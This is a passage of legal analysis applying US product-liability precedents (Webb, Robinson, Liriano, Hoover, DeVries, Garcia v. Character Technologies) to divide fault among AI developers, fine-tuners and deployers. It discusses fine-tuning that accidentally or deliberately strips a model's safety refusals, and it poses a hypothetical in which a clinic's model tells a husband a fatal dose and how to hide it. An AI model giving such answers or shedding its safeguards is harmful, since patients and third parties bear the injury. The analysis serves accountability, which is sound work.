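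The Supreme Court of California held in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) that the judge was wrong to do so. A supplier of a hazardous material has a duty to warn even the people who encounter it in a finished product. To leave that warning to the buyer, the supplier must prove two things. First, it warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. Second, it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on. Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to warn people, and whether the supplier could have warned them directly.

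Special Electric had not proved it. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but no evidence established that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. There was also evidence that a Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other kinds.

A firm that fine-tunes models for medicine surely knows the general danger that language models make mistakes, but it may not know a specific one, such as that a particular model loses its refusals after a few hours of harmless training. A developer that knew of the specific danger and said nothing would have trouble relying on the firm's general expertise as a defense.

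The 18% is also the share of fault a real jury assigned to a supplier at the top of a chain. It is close to the developer's 20% in the running example, but one verdict about an asbestos broker is weak evidence of what a jury would assign to an AI company.

Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result in *Webb* but objected to letting suppliers rely on what a buyer merely *should* know. She wrote that warning a direct buyer is very little burden, and that if every seller may assume the next one already knows, buyers all along the chain could go unwarned. A developer could assume this of a fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner of a clinic. She also suggested that information technology may now let suppliers find out who uses their materials and warn them. This is partly true for a developer, since a notice on the download page would easily reach the fine-tuner, though probably not the clinic's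 patients.

A month later, the same court considered a claim that materials had injured a worker before they became part of any finished product. Flavio Ramos worked in metal foundries for most of the years from 1972 to 2009 and developed a lung disease. He blamed fumes from molten metal and dust from the plaster, sand, limestone and marble used for moulds. The suppliers relied on the component rule, but in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016) the Supreme Court of California unanimously held that it did not apply, because the materials had allegedly harmed Ramos directly while he used them as the suppliers intended. The court did not decide whether the materials were defective or whether the suppliers could have relied on the foundry to warn its workers.

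*Ramos* suggests that the component rule would not help a developer if a clinic's doctors questioned the base model directly, because there would be no separate finished product to blame.

### When someone else adds the danger

A supplier may also sell a sound product knowing that others will combine it with a dangerous one. Crane and Warren sold valves and pumps to the US Navy during the Second World War, and some went into the aircraft carrier USS *Oriskany*. More than 20 years later, Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the ship's engine and boiler rooms that released asbestos dust from insulation and replacement seals made by other companies. He died of mesothelioma, and his family argued that Crane and Warren could have foreseen that the Navy would use asbestos with their equipment.

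In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another manufacturer's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. Foreseeing the danger does not by itself make the manufacturer liable. The court applied this limit to negligence as well as strict liability, so a victim cannot avoid it by alleging carelessness instead of a defect.

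The judges discussed an earlier case for each exception. In one, makers of power tools faced liability for toxic dust from the grinding discs and the metal. The tools could only be used for grinding, and their power released the dust. In the other, a company designed a factory bin for a spot near an exposed rotating shaft, which caught a worker's arm. The bin's designer had visited the site but never noticed the shaft.

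The court thought a wider rule would be unfair to Crane and Warren. They had no control over what the Navy bought and made no money from the products that injured O'Neil. They would also have had to study every product that someone might use with theirs, and users would have faced too many warnings. But the judges left open what should happen when a product needs a dangerous part to work.

The US Supreme Court answered that question for maritime cases seven years later. Two Navy veterans had developed cancer after working around pumps, turbines and other equipment that, as the Court described it, needed asbestos to function as intended. The manufacturers had delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, and the Navy had added it. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the Court held by six votes to three that a manufacturer must warn when:

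- its product requires the added part
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger

A product can "require" a part because the manufacturer tells buyers to add it, because the original part will need replacing with a similar one, or because the product would be useless without it.

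The majority limited its decision to maritime law, where courts show special concern for sailors. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, relied on the comments to section 5 and argued that the maker of a dangerous part is in the best position to warn about it. He also asked how courts would distinguish a part that a product requires from one that buyers prefer.

A general-purpose model does not require medical fine-tuning, let alone fine-tuning that removes its refusals. Under either opinion in *DeVries*, the developer would not have to warn about such changes merely because it could foresee them. Its position would be worse if it told medical customers to connect the model to a particular drug database that it knew was full of errors, because it would then have directed the dangerous combination. Under *Webb*, the developer may still have to warn about weaknesses in the model itself, including refusals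 that it knows are easy to remove.

### Raw material or designed part?

A base model is like silicone or steel in that it has many possible uses, the developer can't follow them all, and the buyer often knows its own field better. But the model's refusals depend on the developer's design choices, and a victim might be able to point to a safer way of training the same model, while a raw material like sand has no safer design. A base model therefore seems closer to Komatsu's press, a designed machine with its own safety device. On that view, a court could find the model's design defective even if another company built the finished product.

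The bulk-supplier conditions don't fit a base model very well either. A deployer that adds only instructions and its own logo has hardly changed the model, and a small clinic is not a sophisticated buyer of AI. The developer has a better argument when a specialist firm has retrained the model, because the retraining may have created the danger.

Even a designed part is not defective merely because it fails to protect people from someone else's mistake. The Supreme Court of Tennessee discussed a federal case in which a worker fell into an open pit around a furnace. His employer had designed the installation, and the furnace heated and stored metal properly. The federal court declined to find the furnace defective for failing to protect him from the pit.

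The furnace case would help the developer in the running example if the wrong dose came from the fine-tuner's own data. The developer could compare the bad data to the pit and argue that it had no duty to build a model that would catch the mistake. The patient could answer that the developer had built the refusals into the model to prevent this kind of answer, and that they failed under ordinary fine-tuning. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court's choice might depend on what the developer had told buyers about the refusals. If the wrong dose was already in the base model, the developer is closer to Special Electric, because the danger was in what it supplied.

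The patient would need internal evidence from the developer to prove much of this. Mozilla (2025) proposes that companies along the AI value chain share responsibility where someone can show fault, with easier rules of proof and better access to evidence.

An article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), draws on the law of components and raw materials to suggest what courts should consider in AI cases:

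- the relative expertise of the companies involved
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which the deployer uses the system
- whether a component supplier should foresee specific uses and risks
- how far each company participated in the outcome that caused harm

These factors are broader than section 5, and they suit a model that passes through several firms. They are also compatible with *O'Neil*, which held that foreseeability alone is not enough for liability. But they would not produce an obvious answer in the running example, because a court would still have to decide which facts mattered more. The fine-tuner and the clinic chain know more about medicine, and the fine-tuner could most easily have tested the model's dosing answers after training it. The developer was in the best position to make the refusals harder to remove.

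### Google and Character.AI

A federal court in Florida applied the component rule to an AI model in May 2025. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. He became intensely attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, so the judge had to take Garcia's factual allegations as true and decide whether they made a plausible case.

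According to the complaint, the founders developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to continue developing the technology. They left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it. She also alleged that Google Cloud supplied specialised computing hardware from May 2023, and that the app could not have been a product without it.

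Google denied responsibility, arguing that it had not made or distributed the app and was only an investor and service provider. It also argued that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google part in Character.AI, or any substantial role Google played in integrating one.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the component claim against Google proceed because Garcia had alleged that Google contributed its own technology to the app. The judge accepted that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. The judge also thought the alleged cloud partnership involved Google heavily enough to support a claim of substantial participation. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell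 to read too much into what it wrote.

The judge treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. The distinction reduces the uncertainty about whether software is a product, though a claim about one dangerous answer may be harder to treat as a design claim than a claim about missing age checks.

The reasoning on participation is generous to Garcia. Section 5 requires a role in integrating the component into the product's design, and supplying computing power is not obviously design work. The order itself cites an earlier case in which a court found that designing car seats with a carmaker was not substantial participation. Garcia's allegation that the model came from Google seems a better basis for treating Google as a component supplier, but she would have needed to prove it.

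The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it. Garcia alleged that Google employees had reported that LaMDA posed dangers to users, and that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs. The judge contrasted those services with Twitter's in an earlier case, where terrorists had used the platform "just like everyone else".

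The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether Google's technology was in the app or how much fault Google should bear, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's use of section 5. Another victim can cite the order to argue that a similar claim should survive an early motion to dismiss, but the judge did not find Google liable.

### Published weights and standard access

A developer that publishes weights and never deals with the firms that download them is much less involved than Google allegedly was. It does not participate in integrating the model into anyone's product, so a plaintiff suing it under section 5 would have to prove that the model was defective in itself. The developer's 20% in the running example depends on a finding that the model was defective in its design or in the warnings that came with it.

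The remark in *Garcia* about public technology would probably not protect this developer. It concerned a company that might have built something similar to LaMDA, whereas a firm that downloads published weights puts the developer's actual model into its product, which makes the model a component in the usual sense.

Selling standard access is also unlikely to count as substantial participation if every customer gets the same interface, documentation and technical support. A Komatsu technician installed the presses in Sharp's factory, and Komatsu still won in the trial court. However, a developer that runs the model on its own servers has a continuing relationship with its customers and earns money from their use of the model. Crane and Warren had no continuing relationship with the asbestos makers and earned no money from them, and the court in *O'Neil* relied on both points. A developer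 that still controls the model would also find it harder to argue that the danger was beyond its control.

The developer's position changes if its engineers work on the customer's product. Suppose they helped the clinic chain choose a model for dosing questions, wrote the model's instructions and decided which refusals to relax. That would resemble the participation described in the comments to section 5, so the developer could be liable even if the base model itself was not defective. A developer may therefore reduce its legal risk by refusing to help a clinic use the model safely. The exception for technical advice reduces this problem, but advice and design are hard to separate when a few lines of instructions can change how a chatbot behaves.

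## When does fine-tuning shift fault away from the original developer?

Fine-tuning happens after the developer releases the model, so the developer can argue that the model that injured the patient was no longer the one it supplied. Manufacturers have often made this argument in American courts when a customer cut or unbolted part of a machine before someone got hurt, and states have answered it in different ways.

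In New York, a manufacturer is not liable for the design of a safe product that someone else made dangerous by substantially modifying it, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. Courts in other states ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the change and guarded against it. If so, the jury weighs the change when it divides the fault. An Ohio court wrote in 1995 that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can itself be a design defect.

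The American Law Institute's volume on products liability also favours the more flexible approach. Comment p to section 2 treats an alteration as relevant to whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the harm, and how the jury compares responsibility. It also recognises that some alterations are so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that the manufacturer has no duty to guard against them.

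### A hole in the safety gate

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked for about three weeks at Plastic Jewel Parts, a New York company. He operated a machine that pressed melted plastic between two moulds. Its manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had covered the moulds with a metal gate with a Plexiglas window and wired the machine to run only when the gate was closed. But Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which the closed gate made impossible. The company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window, so the machine could run with a hand inside. On 15 October 1971, Robinson's hand went through the hole and the moulds closed on it.

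Reed-Prentice knew what its customer was doing, because its representatives had visited the factory shortly before the sale and seen two identical machines with holes in their gates. Plastic Jewel's manager had asked for a gate that would suit the work, and Reed-Prentice had refused to change the design. Robinson's expert described two changes that would have made the job safe, one costing $200 and the other $400 to $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000. The jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice and the rest to Plastic Jewel.

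New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, eliminated the manufacturer's 40% share in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980). Six of the seven judges measured the manufacturer's duty at the time of sale, when the gate still worked. They agreed that a manufacturer must plan for some unintended uses, such as prying open a can with a screwdriver, but it does not have to design a product that nobody can abuse or track what owners do to each machine. When a customer deliberately defeats a safety feature, they held, it makes no difference that the manufacturer could have foreseen it. They acknowledged that this could leave an injured worker with nobody to sue, because workers' compensation law bars claims against the employer.

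Judge Fuchsberg, the only dissenter in *Robinson*, compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a child. He cited cases from New Jersey, California and Michigan to show that a customer's misuse was only one factor in deciding whether the manufacturer had been careful. He also thought Reed-Prentice should have warned the workers, since an inexperienced 17-year-old might assume that a gate with a hole in it still protected him. The majority's reasoning is harder to accept when the manufacturer had already seen the misuse before selling another machine than when it might only have guessed that misuse would happen.

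If a court applied *Robinson* to the medical model in the running example, the developer's 20% share would fall to zero. If the other shares stayed in proportion, the fine-tuner would bear about 56% of the $1,000,000 loss ($562,500), the clinic chain about 38% ($375,000) and the patient about 6% ($62,500). In a state that follows comment p, the jury could still assign the developer 20% if the patient proved a defect or carelessness.

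### A missing guard on a meat grinder

*Robinson* left open whether a manufacturer must warn about the danger of a change that it had no duty to prevent. Luis Liriano's case settled that question in New York. Liriano was also 17, had recently immigrated, and had worked for a week in the meat department of the Super Associated grocery store. In 1993, the store's grinder caught his hand on perhaps the third time he used it, and he lost the hand and part of his forearm.

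Hobart had sold the grinder in or before 1961 with a fixed guard that kept hands away from the grinding mechanism. In 1962 it began labeling new grinders with a warning against removing the guard, but this machine had no such label. Hobart later learned that some customers were forcing the guards off. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), whose article *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* is critical of the outcome, report from the parties' briefs that the guard stayed on for more than 30 years until Super removed it a few weeks before the accident.

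The trial judge dismissed every claim except the one that Hobart had failed to warn. The jury assigned 5% of the liability on that claim to Hobart, 95% to Super and nothing to Liriano. The judge thought it unreasonable to find Liriano blameless and held a second trial on his share alone. The jury in that trial assigned him one third. The judge did not reopen the 5-to-95 split between the companies, so it applied to the remaining two thirds. The final shares were therefore about 3.3% for Hobart, 63.3% for Super and 33.3% for Liriano.

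On a loss of $300,000, these shares come to $10,000 for Hobart, $190,000 for Super and $100,000 for Liriano. Liriano had sued only Hobart, which then brought Super into the case, so without Hobart's small share of the fault, Liriano would have recovered nothing in this lawsuit. Under joint and several liability, Hobart would pay Liriano $200,000 and seek $190,000 of it from Super.

Hobart argued on appeal that *Robinson* should defeat the warning claim too. The federal appeals court referred the question to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which limited *Robinson* to design claims in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998). The court reasoned that the arguments against making a manufacturer design for every later change were weaker, or did not apply, when the claim was only that it should have warned people.

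The federal court then had to decide whether a jury could find that Hobart should have given a warning, even though most people know that meat grinders are dangerous. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), the Second Circuit said that a warning can tell people about a safer alternative as well as a danger. For example, a road sign can tell drivers that the hill ahead is steep, which they can see for themselves, and that there is a flatter road, which they may not know about. A label on the grinder could have told Liriano that guards were available and that he should not work without one. A jury could find that a careful manufacturer would have provided this information, even if the danger was obvious.

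The court also made causation easier to prove. Once Liriano had shown that the lack of such a warning tends to lead to injuries like his, Hobart had to produce evidence that a label would have made no difference. Bowbeer, a lawyer at 3M, and Killoran, a lawyer in private practice, object strongly to this. They point out that Liriano could not read English and that another label, telling users to keep their fingers out of the grinder, had come off before he used it. These facts make it doubtful that one more label would have saved his hand. Their wider complaint, that the ruling encourages pointless warnings about obvious dangers, is less convincing where the warning describes a precaution people may not know about.

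One of the federal judges, Jon Newman, recognised that the ruling might discourage manufacturers from fitting guards at all, since Hobart was liable for not warning about the loss of a guard it had chosen to provide. He doubted they would do so, partly because they could avoid liability with a cheap notice.

A developer can state in its documentation that fine-tuning may weaken safeguards, which is like the sign about the steep hill. It can also tell fine-tuners which test to run afterwards and what to do if the model fails it, which is like the sign about the other road. Under *Liriano*, the more specific notice could matter even if every medical AI firm already knew the general risk.

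### Testing the model before and after

The parties may disagree about whether fine-tuning contributed to a model's dangerous answer, whereas anyone can see a hole or a missing guard on a machine. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results. They write mainly about European law, but the method would be just as useful to an expert witness in the United States.

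Hacker and Holweg would allocate liability by comparing the original model with the modified one. If the original does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the company that modified it would be liable. If it does, its developer would be liable. Where the original model and the modification both contribute, the two companies could be jointly and severally liable. The proposal generally protects developers, but not those who failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations.

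Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so an expert would have to ask the original and fine-tuned models the patient's question, and variations on it, many times. The expert should also test both models with and without the clinic's settings, instructions and reference documents, since any of these can change an answer. This would help separate the clinic's contribution from the fine-tuner's.

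Suppose that the base model recommends a dangerous dose in 2 of 1,000 runs and the fine-tuned model does so in 180. Fine-tuning then accounts for about 99% of the dangerous answers, and the fine-tuner can hardly blame the base model. If the figures are instead 100 and 150, fine-tuning accounts for only a third of the dangerous answers. A patient who has to show that fine-tuning more likely than not caused her injury would then struggle, even though Hacker and Holweg would allow for joint liability here. She might do better to argue that the fine-tuner was careless to sell the model for dosing advice at all, because without that sale she would have received no answer from it.

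Statistical significance is also an awkward cut-off because it depends on how many times the expert runs the test as well as how often the model fails. With enough runs, even a very rare failure becomes significant. A court should probably pay more attention to the size of the difference.

None of this is possible if the original model is no longer available. Anyone can keep a copy of published weights, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers may have replaced the version the fine-tuner used. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models. If a developer had not deposited its model, a new law could presume that the model was defective or the developer at fault until the developer proved that the original did not produce the harmful output. The developer could show its evidence in confidence to a neutral third party. Hacker and Holweg think courts are unlikely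 to create this presumption without legislation.

### Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident

The before-and-after test can mislead a court when ordinary fine-tuning breaks a safeguard that was fragile from the start. In the running example, the base model refuses the patient's question and the fine-tuned model answers it. Under the test, the fine-tuner alone would be at fault, even though the developer may have sold a model whose refusals could not survive ordinary fine-tuning.

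A case about a post hole digger is close to this situation. In October 2004, Jessica Bowers, aged 16, was steadying a digger that her stepfather had borrowed from a farmer when its spinning shaft caught her jacket and severed her arm. The shaft was meant to have a plastic shield. The farmer, Peter Smith, had removed it after about four years because it kept hitting the ground and breaking. A new shield cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit, but he expected it to break too. One of the manufacturer's engineers testified that the shield had sometimes touched the ground during field trials, but the company never tested how much contact it could withstand.

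The jury awarded about $8.8 million and assigned 35% of the liability to the distributor, 30% to the manufacturer, 30% to Smith, 3% to the stepfather and 2% to the dealer. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict six to one in *Hoover v. New Holland N. Am., Inc.* (2014). The majority explained that *Robinson* protects a manufacturer whose product was safe when sold, and that a jury could find this one was not, because the shield itself was defective. The majority did not accept that every safety device has to last as long as the machine. The dissenting judge, Robert Smith, thought it obvious that the farmer was mainly to blame, since he had ignored large warning labels and thrown the shield away. He suspected that the jury had simply looked for defendants with money.

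The patient's best answer to *Robinson* is probably *Hoover*. The fine-tuner in the running example did not intend to remove the refusals, just as Smith did not intend to disable a working shield. A new digger would also have passed a before-and-after test, because its shield was still intact.

An expert could test whether the refusals were too fragile by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on a similar amount of harmless medical text. If the refusals fail again, the failure can't be blamed on anything peculiar to the fine-tuner's data. The expert could then repeat the test on a comparable model with sturdier safeguards, to show that a safer design was feasible. If the refusals fail only with the fine-tuner's own data, the developer has a much better defence.

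The developer can foresee this problem, because researchers have shown that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. It can also run these experiments before release with the kinds of data its customers are likely to use. Only the fine-tuner can test the finished medical model before selling it. A jury could therefore reasonably assign a share of fault to each, as in the original example. The *Hoover* jury assigned more than twice as much to the companies behind the machine as to the man who took off the shield, but one verdict is little guide to what another jury would do.

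### Fine-tuning that removes safeguards on purpose

Suppose the fine-tuner's customers find the model's refusals annoying, so the fine-tuner trains it on thousands of examples that answer the questions it used to refuse. This is much closer to cutting a hole in the gate. Under *Robinson*, the developer would have a strong defence to a design claim, even if it knew that firms were doing this. The fine-tuner foresaw the change, since that was the purpose of the training, and could have tested what else the model would now say.

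New York has an exception for products that the manufacturer purposely built to work without their safety feature. A developer that gave customers a setting to turn off medical refusals could fall within it. Merely publishing a model's weights seems different, since almost any published model can be retrained. No court in the cases discussed here had to make that distinction for software.

In a state where courts consider foreseeability, the patient could still argue that the developer should have made the refusals harder to remove, but she would need to show that a better method existed at a reasonable cost. The *Robinson* jury assigned 40% of the fault to Reed-Prentice, which suggests that jurors may hold a manufacturer partly responsible for deliberate tampering if it knew about the tampering and refused an inexpensive solution. But a developer that publishes a model and never hears from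 the people who download it knows much less about them than Reed-Prentice knew about Plastic Jewel.

If the original model refuses harmful requests nearly every time and the modified model nearly always answers them, the fine-tuning removed the safeguard. The fine-tuner's training data and internal messages would show whether the fine-tuner intended this. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat removing safeguards by changing a model's weights as a substantial modification, however little computing power it takes.

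A warning claim is harder to assess. The fine-tuner does not need a warning about a change it made deliberately, but Hobart had a duty to warn the worker even though Super had removed the guard. The clinic and its patients are in the worker's position because they may not know that the model once had stronger safeguards. Hobart could have put a label on the grinder, but a developer has no obvious equivalent because the fine-tuner and the clinic control what patients see. The claim would therefore be stronger if the developer dealt with the clinic directly.

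### Fine-tuning that adds a dangerous ability

Sometimes the danger comes from an ability the fine-tuner added. Suppose the base model cannot calculate chemotherapy doses. The fine-tuner trains it on hospital records until it can, but the fine-tuned model recommends twice the safe dose for children. The developer might foresee that someone would use its model in cancer treatment, but it could not have tested an ability that did not yet exist. The fine-tuner chose the records and could have checked the doses with a paediatric oncologist.

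The developer should owe nothing for this error under either approach, unless a flaw in the original model also contributed. It probably had no duty to warn about the new ability either, because New York's rule on products used together resembles the one in *DeVries*, and a general-purpose model doesn't need hospital records to work. The New York rule comes from the Court of Appeals' decision in *In the Matter of Eighth Judicial District Asbestos Litigation* (2016).

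It can be hard to tell whether an ability is new, because a base model may already be able to calculate the doses but do so only when asked in the right way. To check, an expert could give the base model carefully worded questions and a few worked examples. If it makes the same mistake with children's doses, the fine-tuning probably brought out an existing ability. The developer could still argue that its model was not defective, but it could no longer say that the dangerous ability came entirely from someone else.

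### Zhang's proposal

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that existing liability rules wrongly treat fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. Zhang would treat it as "capability reconfiguration", because it changes how the model behaves, what risks it poses and which uses it suits. The proposal has five elements:

- **Control.** Responsibility follows the ability to control the risk. In the running example, the fine-tuner would answer for its choice of medical data and the developer for the original safety training.
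- **A continuing duty of care.** The duty covers the whole fine-tuning process, so a single test at the end might not be enough.
- **Separate liability for data.** A mislabelled dosing table could be a basis for liability in its own right.
- **Objective foreseeability.** When fine-tuning expands what a model can do, the test is what a company should have foreseen, whatever it actually expected.
- **Disclosure and records.** Companies must disclose risks and keep records, which could preserve the evidence needed for a before-and-after test.

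Zhang also identifies four risks fine-tuning creates. It can compound biases already in the model, and new abilities can extend into areas the fine-tuner never intended. The modified model may not suit the setting where someone deploys it. Liability can become so fragmented that it no longer matches who was in control.

This describes fine-tuning more accurately than the word "use" does, and the record-keeping rule would help almost everyone except a company that wants to conceal what it did. But when safeguards fail by accident, the developer and the fine-tuner each controlled part of what went wrong, so the control principle has the same problem as assigning liability layer by layer.

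### Can a small fine-tuner be expected to know?

One objection to holding fine-tuners responsible is that many are small and know far less about the model than its developer does. A five-person medical software firm cannot inspect the base model's training data or repeat the developer's safety research. Williams and colleagues address this problem in their advice to regulators. They expect developers will need duties to reduce the risks of later modification. They would also consider direct duties for firms that modify models where those firms can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

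Hacker and Holweg would simplify compliance procedures for small firms but would not reduce their liability. They are right that a patient's injuries are no less serious because the company responsible was small. A small firm can also do some useful testing without knowing how the base model works. A firm that sells medical advice could take the modest precaution of asking the base and fine-tuned models a few hundred dosing questions and having a pharmacist check the answers.

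The objection is more persuasive when jurors assign percentages of fault, because they can weigh what each party knew and could do, and could shift part of a small firm's share to the developer. The firm's size is a poor excuse if it skipped a free test that the developer had recommended. But in a state that follows *Robinson*, jurors can shift fault to the developer only if the patient first proves that the original model was defective or that the developer should have given a better warning.

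## Does deliberate misuse by a user relieve the companies upstream?

When a user deliberately uses a model to hurt someone, the companies behind the model can argue that the user alone is responsible for the crime. If a court agrees, the crime is a **superseding cause**, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of all liability.

Suppose that in the running example the patient's husband asks the clinic's model how much of her medicine would be fatal and how to hide it in food. The model tells him, and he poisons her. She survives with the same $1,000,000 loss. A jury finds all three companies careless but puts most of the fault on the husband. The table uses illustrative percentages and assumes several liability.

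| Party | Share of fault | Owes if the crime is not superseding | Owes if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Fine-tuner | 20% | $200,000 | $0 |
| Clinic chain | 10% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Husband | 60% | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |

The husband is in prison and has no money. If a court finds that his crime was a superseding cause, the companies owe nothing, and the patient has a claim for the whole loss against someone who can't pay it. Otherwise, comparative fault reduces what each company owes, but she can still collect $400,000 from them, and possibly more in a state with joint and several liability. A court could also relieve one company and not another, for example if the clinic had reason to suspect the husband and the developer had never heard of him.

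### When a later crime relieves an earlier wrongdoer

Many state courts start from the American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Torts* (1965). Section 442 lists considerations for deciding whether a later event is a superseding cause, which relieves the defendant of liability. They include whether the event caused a different kind of harm from the one expected, whether it seems extraordinary in hindsight, and how blameworthy the later actor was. Under section 448, someone else's intentional tort or crime is normally a superseding cause even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity for it, unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that somebody might take that opportunity.

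Section 449 goes further. If the likelihood of another person's misconduct is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless, that misconduct does not relieve the defendant of liability. For example, if a landlord leaves a broken lock on the front door after several break-ins and an intruder attacks a tenant, the intruder's crime does not relieve the landlord, because the lock was there to keep intruders out.

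The third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm (2010) largely replaces these lists with one test. A careless person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, and the same limit applies when someone else's act intervenes. In one illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, so he would be liable if she shot somebody, but he isn't liable for the broken toe.

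Under this test, the patient's case depends on what each company did wrong. If the fine-tuner carelessly weakened refusals that would have blocked questions about poisoning, the husband's crime is the kind of harm those refusals were meant to prevent. If its only mistake was a mislabelled dosing table, the patient's case is much weaker. The danger of the table was that it might cause accidental overdoses, so a deliberate poisoning that happens to involve it looks more like the case of the dropped shotgun.

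Under California's standard jury instruction on criminal acts, a company that blames a criminal has to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that another person would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit that type of act. This wording may matter more than either Restatement because most of the current lawsuits against OpenAI are in California.

### Does comparative fault make the doctrine unnecessary?

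The doctrine of superseding cause developed when courts had few ways to divide a loss. Without it, a slightly careless defendant might have had to pay for all the harm a far more careless person later caused. Once juries can assign 10% of the fault to one party and 90% to another, it is less clear why any careless party should escape liability entirely.

The US Supreme Court kept the doctrine of superseding cause for maritime cases in *Exxon Co., U.S.A. v. Sofec, Inc.* (1996). In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Houston* broke away from a mooring off Oahu, Hawaii, during a storm. Its captain brought it safely out to sea but didn't have anyone plot its position on a chart, and about two hours later it ran onto a reef. Exxon sued the companies responsible for the mooring, including its manufacturer, Sofec. The trial judge found the captain's navigation extraordinarily negligent and treated it as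 the superseding cause of the loss, so Exxon recovered nothing.

Exxon argued that maritime law already divided damages by fault, so a court should compare the faulty mooring with the bad navigation. The justices unanimously disagreed, reasoning that courts divide a loss only among parties whose conduct was a proximate cause of it, and that superseding cause is one of the rules for identifying those parties. Their reasoning is logically sound, but it doesn't explain why proximate cause should exclude the mooring companies. The captain had already escaped the danger created by the breakaway, which helps to justify the result. Exxon was also both the injured party and responsible for its captain's conduct, so the decision did not leave an innocent victim without compensation.

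The Connecticut Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Barry v. Quality Steel Products, Inc.* (2003). Two carpenters fell from a roof when the brackets supporting their platform failed. The companies that made and sold the brackets blamed the carpenters' employer, and the jury, which had been instructed on superseding cause, found for the companies. The court reversed and abandoned the doctrine for cases in which a defendant blames someone else's later negligence. It reasoned that ordinary proximate cause already excludes remote harms, that dividing damages by fault protects a less culpable defendant from paying for a much more culpable one, and that a separate instruction on superseding cause mainly confuses jurors.

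*Barry* would help a patient whose clinic was merely careless with the model. It might not help her against a developer that blames her husband, because the court expressly kept the doctrine for unforeseeable intentional wrongs and crimes. *Sofec* and *Barry* therefore differ much more on careless intermediaries than on criminals.

### Fertiliser turned into bombs

Two lawsuits about fertiliser are the closest precedents involving a general-purpose product that criminals adapted to kill people. The first followed the April 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. The bombers used ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel. Victims sued ICI Explosives, which made the chemical in two grades. The explosive grade is more porous, so it absorbs fuel more easily. The victims alleged that ICI had sold the explosive grade as ordinary fertiliser, and that a buyer using a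 false name had bought 80 bags of it from a farmers' cooperative in Kansas.

In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the pretrial dismissal of the case because it considered the bombing a superseding cause under Oklahoma law. The judges thought very few people could obtain the right ingredients for such a bomb, mix them properly and set them off. They concluded that ICI had no reason to expect this crime, even though criminals had used ammonium nitrate bombs before.

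The second lawsuit followed the bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993. The building's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued fertiliser manufacturers, arguing that they could have used additives to make their products harder to detonate. Another federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999). It held that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent this criminal use and that the terrorists' acts broke the chain of causation. The fertiliser became dangerous only after the terrorists combined it with other ingredients.

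A developer could cite both decisions, because its model has many lawful uses and it neither chose the criminal nor shared the criminal's purpose. The argument from *Arcadian*, where the terrorists had to alter the fertiliser, is stronger if the criminal retrained the model than if the criminal only typed a question and left the model unaltered.

The reasoning in *Gaines-Tabb* is less helpful to developers. The judges relied on how hard it was to build the bomb, whereas the complaint about a dangerous model is often that it makes a difficult crime easier. A model that explained which ingredients to buy and how to mix them would remove some of the difficulty that made the bombing hard to foresee. This matters less if the criminal could have found the same instructions elsewhere in a few minutes, and the victim may then struggle to prove even factual cause.

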